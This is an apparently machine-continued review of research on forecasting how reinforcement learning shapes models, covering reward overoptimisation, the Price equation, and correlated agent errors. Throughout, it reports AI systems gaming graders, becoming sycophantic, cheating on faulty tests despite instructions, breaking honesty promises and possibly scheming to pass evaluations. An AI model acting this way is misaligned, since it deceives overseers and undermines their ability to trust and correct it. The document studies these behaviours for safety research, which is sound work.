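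A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how good a system optimised against it can become. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges of creative writing that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model optimised against the immediate judge reached a higher peak score from the same gold model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference.

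The amount of preference data has a clearer effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. In their model, where true values are normally distributed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

If K isn't the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow no faster than log M, because the data can't support further optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxies, log M did about as well as √log M.

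Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances are additive, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run of length d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

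### Rare errors that erase the gain

Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original, where the proxy is more reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

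Suppose that, with probability 1/t², the original model produces an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t. A new policy can produce such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average proxy score by at least 10, however large t is. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required if the errors followed a standard normal distribution.

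| Size of error, t | Share of answers with such errors | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 50,000 |

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so the average true value barely changes, provided true values are not themselves heavy-tailed. If the errors are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that making them common requires a very large KL divergence from the original policy.

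Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the best policy's average true value grow without limit if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where errors are heavy-tailed and depend on true value. In this case, optimisation drives true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter.

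The theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of text that one of the models overrated. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, since a bounded error can't be heavy-tailed.

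*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests limiting the agent's capabilities instead. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent does worse by pursuing the proxy than by ignoring it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A less capable agent can still benefit from pursuing the proxy.

### What happens when developers edit the reward model

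Developers who notice that a model pads its answers or overuses lists usually change the reward model and train again. In November 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether they could predict the result first. They sampled answers from the current policy and scored each with the old and new reward models. For any feature f, such as the number of list markers, they predicted:

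change in f ≈ κ × Cov(f, change in score)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive if the edit raises the scores of answers with more of the feature. The multiplier κ depends on how far training goes. Training is at equilibrium when the gain in reward from moving further from the original policy no longer exceeds the added KL penalty. At that point, the bounded-choice formula gives κ = 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

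For example, suppose half the answers to a prompt contain a list, and an edit adds 0.001 to the score of each answer with a list. The covariance is 0.00025. With λ = 0.005, the share of answers with a list should rise by 0.00025/0.005, or five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues trained each of six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model against eight edited reward models and an unedited control, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps. They fixed their forecasts in advance. The main analysis excluded two of the edits because they made answers grow until many hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes where they were consistent. They also explained 82% of the variation in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for a rival method that measured how much the score fell when a feature was deleted.

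But the changes were much smaller than the equilibrium prediction. The fitted values of κ were between 41 and 49, while 1/λ was 200. To test whether the runs had been too short, Wang and colleagues made 18 runs of 400 steps with three penalties, using a reward model that favoured formatting and a control. The table shows how much formatting the edit added per answer, counting headers, bold text and list markers.

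| Penalty weight λ | Added per step at first | Added in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 7.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 3.9 |

At equilibrium, a penalty four times as large should cut the final change to a quarter, but the change fell only to about half. The response did level off, so lack of time wasn't the main reason. Wang and colleagues suggest that training itself pulls the model back towards its starting point, perhaps because each update has a limited size. If this pull acts like an extra penalty λ₀, the final change is proportional to 1/(λ + λ₀) instead of 1/λ. A λ₀ of 0.0065 fits all three curves well. But in a later experiment, the best value was 0.0029 when the edit favoured formatting and zero when the edit discouraged it, so a forecaster can't assume the same λ₀ for other edits.

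Wang and colleagues also forecast how each of six edits would change the gap between the proxy score and a gold score from two stronger reward models. Their ranking of the edits was almost perfect over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of training, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best tended to be the worst. The ranking did not reverse when they replaced the proxy with reward models trained on more data, which is a more typical upgrade.

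### The missing measure of true value

For these curves, a developer knows the size of the reward model and can calculate or estimate the KL divergence, but has to fit α and β to measurements of true value. In the experiments, another model usually supplied these measurements. Raychev and colleagues' gold model, for example, agreed with readers' votes on 79% of new pairs of stories. Human judgement is not always a reliable substitute. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

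The curves are most useful when measuring true value is possible but expensive. A developer can then pay experts to check a small sample of answers at several distances, fit the curve and estimate where it will peak. If checking is cheap, the developer has less need for a forecast, because they can reward the true result or stop when it gets worse. If nobody can check the work, as with a long research plan whose flaws experts would miss, the developer has no data for fitting the curve.

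Reusing constants measured on a task that people can check is risky. Wang found that the same model fooled two judges to different degrees, although both were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. One judge was fooled sooner and ended up accepting 99% of the model's wrong answers, while the other ended up accepting 91%. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may break down for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose, which their models could not do. The heavy-tail result has a similar limitation because it depends on errors too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

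The forecast for edited reward models avoids this problem if it is limited to features of the answers, because it then needs only samples and two sets of scores. A developer can use it to predict that a new reward model will lead to longer answers, but someone still has to judge whether longer answers are better.

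## How reinforcement learning changes the frequency of traits

The forecast for edited reward models is based on which features of an answer go with higher scores. The same idea applies to any trait, meaning any countable property of a model's outputs, such as flattery or reasoning about the grader (the program or model that scores the answers). Reinforcement learning makes some outputs more probable and others less. A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the outputs that become more probable, even if nobody meant to reward it.

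### The Price equation

Suppose a fifth of a model's responses flatter the user and earn a reward of 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. If each response's share grows in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering responses after one round is:

0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56 = 28.6%

In 1970, George Price published a general equation for changes of this kind in evolving populations. Let s be a response's trait score, which is 1 if it flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the factor by which its probability changes during the round, which is 0.8/0.56 = 1.43 for flattering responses and 0.5/0.56 = 0.89 for the others. The Price equation is:

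change in average s = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

The covariance is the average of w × s minus the product of the two averages. The average of w is always 1, because probabilities add up to 1 before and after the round. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 1.43 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.086, so the share rises from 20% to 28.6%, as before.

The second term covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one round to the next, as when offspring differ from their parents in biology. If one in ten flattering responses stopped being flattering when copied, this term would be 0.2 × 1.43 × (−0.1) = −0.029, and the share would rise only to 25.7%. For written responses the term is zero, because a text is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. The term can matter for features inside the network, because training can change how strongly the same text activates them.

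If the rewards stayed the same, each round would multiply the odds of flattery by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and after ten rounds 96% of responses would flatter. Real training doesn't follow this simple rule, but the Price equation still holds, because w stands for whatever change in probability took place. No training run could therefore contradict the equation, and it gives a forecast only if w is known in advance.

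### Traits that nobody targeted

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) looks for the same effect in language models. In the paper, a trait hitchhikes if training makes it more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it.

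Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Except in a control group, each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. This suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they gave the models 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checked how much the answer changed with the suggestion.

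Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. In the other groups, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. This makes sense for a model that is bad at arithmetic, because copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing among four options. When suggestions are right 25% of the time, copying earns no more than guessing.

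Soubki and colleagues estimated w by taking responses from just before each update and calculating their probability under the updated model. They added up the covariances over 100 updates, and the totals were within 0.033 of the change they measured directly, averaged over three runs. On this scale, 1 means the suggestion always decides the answer.

In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics for 20 updates and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They froze the layers that computed these features, which made the second term of the equation zero. The correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. Features that correlated with high reward at the start generally became stronger and those that correlated with low reward became weaker, but the initial correlation did not predict the size of the change. Most of the change came in the first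 three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving for longer.

Because the equation is true by definition, the close agreement in both experiments shows only that the sampling worked. Each estimate also required the updated model, whose traits the researchers could measure directly. Soubki and colleagues therefore call their method accounting rather than forecasting. To forecast a whole run, they would need a closure, a rule that gives the next covariance from quantities known now. Ustaomeroglu and Qu require the same of a good macroscopic summary.

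Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and the team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Separating the pressures could help developers choose a remedy. For example, changing the grader so that it no longer rewards flattery can help if that reward is why flattery spreads, but not if flattery spreads because it happens to appear in correct answers.

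### Forecasting before training starts

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) goes from accounting to forecasting. Reflection AI trained Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, using a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training makes each response more or less probable according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. For a trait that appears in a share π of responses, the company derived:

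dL/dt ≈ 2k × g × π(1 − π)

Here L is the log-odds of the trait, ln(π/(1 − π)), and t is training time. The advantage g is the number of standard deviations by which responses with the trait outscore the others in their group. The constant k describes how fast the model learns under the training recipe. Before reinforcement learning began, Reflection AI measured π and g from a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fitted k to a single completed run.

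A trait spreads if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative and barely changes if g is close to zero. The factor π(1 − π) makes rare traits spread slowly, because few responses carry them. With the same advantage, a trait that starts in 1% of responses takes about 17 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 20%. If shares grew in proportion to reward, it would take about three times as long. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such rich-get-richer effects, which make the model's starting point important.

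Reflection AI used a companion equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 training runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best result the model could reach in several attempts. The equation for traits also predicted whether unwanted habits would become more or less common under different reward functions. Reflection AI used these forecasts to design filters and rewards that reduced unnecessary formatting.

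This prediction is made from outside the model, using a handful of measurable quantities. Its main limitation is that all the runs came from one developer, and k depends on the training recipe, so another developer would have to fit it again. The same report also shows how a starting score can mislead. When Reflection AI rewrote the model's example reasoning to be more concise, its initial conversation score didn't change, but the score then rose much faster during reinforcement learning. The company's reward equation might still have predicted this, because it uses the spread of scores within a group, not their average.

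Selection also can't act on a trait that never appears. Beam rarely admitted that it didn't know an answer, so Reflection AI first trained it on examples, about two thirds of which were abstentions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold for agents that had to learn to switch to another action after a failure. If too few groups of attempts contained a success, training only strengthened the agent's existing habits. Above the threshold, the agent discovered the new action and used it under other rules as well. The experiments covered one kind of conflict in a simplified world, and the smaller OLMo-3 model couldn't yet play the games reliably enough to be tested.

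Even when a trait does appear, its advantage can change during the run. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how traits pass from a judge to the model that trains on its scores. None of six quantities measured at the start reliably ranked the paper's nine conditions by how much of the trait would pass to the model, and the strongest correlation was 0.27. In one condition, a measure of the judge's alignment was negative early in the run but rose to 0.28 by step 79, so a forecast based on the early value could have predicted the wrong direction. Forecasters can reduce this risk by measuring g again during training, but each forecast then covers a shorter period.

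### Different motives, same reward

An agent's motives are harder to count than its formatting habits. Mallen's behavioural selection model is meant to predict them with a similar argument. In this model, an AI system is a collection of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that pattern. To apply the model, a forecaster diagrams the causes and effects in training, then works out which motives training would strengthen most.

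Take a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on pleasing a reward model. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that tries to write correct code loses some reward. An agent that tries to pass the tests, right or wrong, does not. The motive that developers intended is therefore at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed, and the model identifies three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum:

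- A reward-seeker pursues the reward itself, or the grader's approval.
- A schemer wants something later, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that training and its developers leave it with influence.
- A patchwork of narrower habits covers each source of reward separately, with one habit for tests and another for pleasing the reward model.

Selection can't separate motives that earn the same reward. In the simple example where shares grow in proportion to reward, two traits with equal rewards keep their initial odds. The behavioural selection model therefore also includes the probability of each motive apart from selection, which depends on factors such as earlier training and how simple the motive is for a network to represent. The model doesn't supply numbers for these probabilities, which limits its use for forecasting.

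Developers can sometimes tell reward-seekers from schemers by offering an agent a real reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, while a schemer may refuse because it wants developers to keep using it. Developers discard models that fail such tests, which adds another round of selection. This can remove reward-seekers and leave schemers that are good at passing.

The motive that training would reward most may also never arise. If training penalises an agent early on for cheating crudely, the agent may never try a subtler form of cheating that training would have rewarded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as far from certain that models will come to pursue reward or something closely tied to being selected. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. A model that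 exploits a faulty test is then following its instructions, so rewarding it no longer reinforces disobedience.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns part of this argument into a toy scaling law. On each attempt in a training environment, the agent either reasons about the reward (reward-seeking) or uses a local skill suited to that environment. Both approaches improve with use, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. Reward-seeking starts out rare but has higher skill on average.

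With only one environment, the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. Adding environments helps reward-seeking if learning to work out what a grader rewards is useful in many of them, while each local skill is useful mainly in its own. In simulations where reward-seeking carried over at least as well as the local skills, it eventually became dominant once there were enough environments. The number needed was roughly a power law in the starting probability of reward-seeking. If the exponent were −1, for example, a model ten times less likely to reason about reward at the start would need ten times as many environments.

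Such a law would be a problem for developers, because they usually add variety to training so that a model's good behaviour carries over more widely. But the argument depends on reward-seeking carrying over better than its rivals. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well without involving reward-seeking, so more varied training might mostly favour general skills like this. The toy model also assumes that skills an agent learns without thinking about reward don't help it on attempts when it does think about reward. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because a coding agent that has guessed what the grader will reward must still write working code. The post proposes testing the law on small language models, where researchers can set the skill advantage and measure how much carries over, because a leading company's training run has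 too many unknowns.

### Later checkpoints of o3

Whenever the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model trying to do what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The more each copy shifts towards the style it believes the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is.

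The reversal is essential because when Højmark and colleagues gave models only one party's preference in earlier trials, the models often inferred that the other parties agreed. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

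They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed relatively little, which is good evidence that the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

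The most striking result comes from a task that the model can finish only by breaking its promise to be honest. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

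Counting how often the models wrote about graders might have missed this change, because both o3 checkpoints did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts on a set of tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Models can also take account of a grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where the text never mentioned a grader.

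However, all the o3 checkpoints come from a single run, so the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in OLMo-3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. Self-preserving answers had also become rarer in the smaller OLMo-3 model by the end of that training.

The failed replication, a course project whose code and results are public, is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning reliably produces reward-seekers. It doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong, because the models and their training differ in many ways. OLMo-3 might have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, for reward-seeking to spread. That would fit the toy scaling law, but because the two models' starting probabilities and skill advantages are unknown, almost any difference in outcome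 would fit it too. A fair test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same total compute for each copy, and measure each with Højmark and colleagues' method.

### Predicting behaviour in new environments

The Price equation describes how common a trait is on a given set of prompts. To predict how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation, a forecaster also needs to know which traits will carry over. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one task or several in a row, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed them in over 250 environments that differed from those in training. They found that salient features of the environments were an important influence on how the agents behaved.

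This kind of experiment measures which goals a training history tends to produce, something the counting arguments about power-seeking leave out. It may also help explain why the CoinRun agent pursued one of two goals that had earned the same reward, since one feature of the level may have been easier to learn than the other. Applying the result to language models requires a further step, because they begin reinforcement learning with habits and knowledge from a vast amount of text.

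Some traits spread beyond the tasks that reward them. Reflection AI trained its model on tasks that required it to ask a simulated customer for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the company had to add penalties to stop it.

Useful traits can spread in the same way. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. They tested the models on more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The models did better on over 80% of the benchmarks than models trained with the same amount of computation. This is encouraging because it suggests that good traits tend to increase together and that developers don't have to reward each one in every setting. But a forecaster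 can't use this result to predict which benchmarks won't improve.

### Is reward the model's goal?

Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may learn to reach for any rubbish it sees, without having any concept of reward. On this view, selecting a model for earning reward does not show that the model wants reward.

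The objection is logically correct, and the Price equation is consistent with it. The equation predicts that rubbish-grabbing will become more common but does not explain why the robot does it. *Physics of RL* also accepts that a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training situation without ever representing reward.

However, Turner's argument shows only that reward-seeking doesn't have to develop. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about how people train AI systems, so the model can form the idea of a grader and act on it. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked an o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but the prompt also revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The checkpoint deliberately gave an even number. Whether such reasoning is common enough to affect forecasts has to be measured, and so far the answer differs between o3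 and OLMo-3.

Another objection is that selection arguments skip over the mechanism. Biologists can say what a gene is, but it is much less clear what training selects in a neural network. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers the idea that circuits, groups of connections that perform some function, compete to survive training. The predictions change greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and as its environment. CarolusRenniusVitellius once saw these definitions as details to fill in later, but now considers them the main problem.

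This is a serious problem for the behavioural selection model, whose cognitive patterns are no better defined than circuits. It matters less for traits in a model's outputs, because an observer can count flattering responses and measure how much more reward they receive without dividing the network into parts. The observer may not need to know the mechanism to predict whether flattery will spread on familiar prompts, but probably does to predict what the model will do in a new situation, because two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

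Details of the training algorithm can affect even simple counts. In one condition of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the judge's reward was a sum over the tokens in a response. The model learned to write short responses, averaging 29.5 characters at step 80, and its KL divergence from the original policy reached 0.91. When the reward was an average per token instead, responses stayed at about 79 characters and the divergence was 0.14. In Reflection AI's equation, a change like this could alter the constant k, the advantage g or both, so a forecaster would have to measure them again before relying on the next prediction.

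## Regularities in large groups of agents and long runs of output

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a trained model at the same time, and each has a 2% chance of cheating on its task. If the copies act independently, about 200 will cheat, and the number will almost always fall between 160 and 240, though nobody can predict which ones will cheat. If instead all the copies get the same task, and 2% of tasks contain a loophole that every copy exploits, the average over many tasks is still 200, but on any one task either none of the copies cheat or all 10,000 do.

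### How much a shared error costs

Let each of N agents make an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of N variances (σ² each) and N(N − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), divided by N². This simplifies to:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The variance is σ²/N when ρ = 0, so it keeps shrinking as the group grows, but it never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive. The group then has the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, a number that can't exceed 1/ρ.

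| Agents | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 1.11 |

Copies of one language model are close to the last column. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.906, so a team of 30 was equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents. Averaging 30 answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers to each question had been scattered evenly around the truth. Three rounds of debate brought the team members' answers much closer together but did not remove their shared error.

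The copies had not influenced each other before the debate, so on any one question their answers varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was often wrong. This is bad for accuracy but useful for forecasting, because a few dozen samples from a model are enough to estimate roughly what the average of 1,000 copies will be on that question. The estimate doesn't carry over to questions nobody has sampled.

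Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%.

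### Opinions that line up like magnets

Agents that exchange messages can also become correlated by persuading each other. In *Physics of Agents*, El and colleagues describe this with the Ising model, in which each atom of a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. The communities they studied usually had 32 agents with different personas or expertise. The agents chose between two answers to a question, then exchanged messages and chose again, for eight rounds. Each agent's prompt specified which contacts the agent tended to agree with (friendly) and which it tended to disagree with (unfriendly).

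Call the two answers yes and no. The probability that an agent says yes in the next round is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = aF + bU + g

F is the number of friendly contacts who now say yes minus the number who say no, U is the same difference for unfriendly contacts, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. If a is 1 and the other terms are zero, an agent with three friendly contacts saying yes and one saying no will say yes 88% of the time.

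El and colleagues fitted the weights on the contacts and 16 numbers that turn the persona and the question into a leaning g. They did this separately for four small models, and for mathematics problems and political statements. They fitted on half the questions and forecast the results on the other half.

| Forecast | Result on new questions |
|---|---|
| Each agent's next answer | 75% to 86% correct |
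| Each agent's answers over the whole run, from the first answers alone | 61% to 77% correct |
| Share of communities with each of five outcomes, such as a majority that switches sides | Off by about 3 points for mathematics and 5 for politics, on average |

The first two scores give equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that didn't, so a rule predicting that no agent changes its mind would score only 50% on the next answer. The third forecast predicts the mix of outcomes across communities, but not which outcome each community will reach. Reruns of an identical community often ended differently, so no forecast from the starting conditions could have been fully accurate.

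Simpler rules sometimes had higher ordinary accuracy than the fitted rule over a whole run. For Qwen3.5-9B on political statements, assuming that no agent changed its answer was 74.8% accurate on new networks, while the best version of the fitted rule was 73.4% accurate. El and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the agents' first answers varied most, because otherwise there would have been little change to predict. The results therefore apply to questions on which a model's first answers vary.

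The fitted weights help explain how the communities behaved. Agents moved towards the views of friendly contacts more strongly than they moved away from those of unfriendly ones, which favours consensus. On mathematics problems, friendly contacts had more influence when their answer was correct, and groups became more accurate as they talked. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the political right.

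### Detailed balance in three states

A single agent that runs for long enough also produces statistics, because it passes through the same states many times. Physicists have a strong condition for movement between states, called detailed balance. Suppose there are 700 agents, with 400 in state A, 200 in B and 100 in C, and some of them move at each step.

| Pair | Moving forward | Moving back |
|---|---|---|
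| A and B | 20% of 400 = 80 | 40% of 200 = 80 |
| B and C | 10% of 200 = 20 | 20% of 100 = 20 |
| C and A | 40% of 100 = 40 | 10% of 400 = 40 |

The traffic between each pair of states cancels out, which is called detailed balance. Stable numbers don't guarantee it. If agents moved from A to B, B to C and C to A with a probability of 40% each, and in the opposite direction with a probability of 10% each, every state would steadily hold a third of the agents, but most of the traffic would go around the loop in one direction. An observer can tell the two cases apart by multiplying the probabilities around the loop in each direction. The product is 0.008 both ways for the table, but 0.064 one way and 0.001 the other in the second case.

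When detailed balance holds, every state f has a number V(f), which works like energy or height:

ln(P(f→g) / P(g→f)) = V(f) − V(g)

In the table, V is 0 for A, 0.69 for B and 1.39 for C, and agents gather where V is low. With 645 states there are 207,690 pairs, but 644 differences in V give the ratio for every pair. V doesn't determine how fast agents move, since doubling the traffic in both directions leaves V unchanged.

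Song and colleagues, most of them physicists at Peking University, measured such transitions in language models. In one task, a model saw a word whose letters added up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce another such word. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only five valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 13. Claude went from TURKEY to ATTITUDE 3,521 times and never back, so there was no ratio to test. GPT-5 Nano found 645 words. For 140 loops of three words, the two products agreed to within the measurement error.

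Song and colleagues then fitted V to the transitions of several agents and checked how closely differences in V matched the measured ratios. For comparison, they replaced the destinations of the transitions with random ones and fitted V again.

| Task | Model | Pairs | Correlation | Correlation with random destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a formula that fits data | Several | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
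| Words adding up to 100 | GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Words adding up to a multiple of 10 | Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Meaningless strings of digits | GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Meaningless strings of digits | Qwen2.5, five sizes | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

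The first two rows are good evidence of a tendency towards detailed balance. The next two contain too few pairs to add much. The correlation for words starting with S is not far above that for the meaningless strings, for which the condition fails. V was also fitted to the same transitions it explains, so these correlations measure how well it fits, not how well it forecasts.

The tasks are also unlike most agents' work. Each step replaced one short text with another, and the model could usually return to the earlier one. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file can't undo that step, so the step has no reverse probability. Song and colleagues expect the description to lose its meaning when states depend heavily on tools and the outside world.

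### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads among them. The agents were given programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

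Vaid tested six commercial models, but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna supplied about 80% of the agents and all the results in the previous paragraph. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In the simplest contagion model, each cheat that an agent sees has the same independent chance of leading it to cheat. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, so the results can test this model. The cheating rates with no cheats and with one cheat in the record determine that chance, and the model then predicts the rate with three.

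| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats, forecast | Three cheats, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 100% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 89% | 68% |

The forecast for gpt-5.6-terra is 21 points too high. Repeated exposure to cheats adds less than it would if each exposure had an independent chance of infecting the model, perhaps because the model does not cheat on certain problems, however many cheats it is exposed to.

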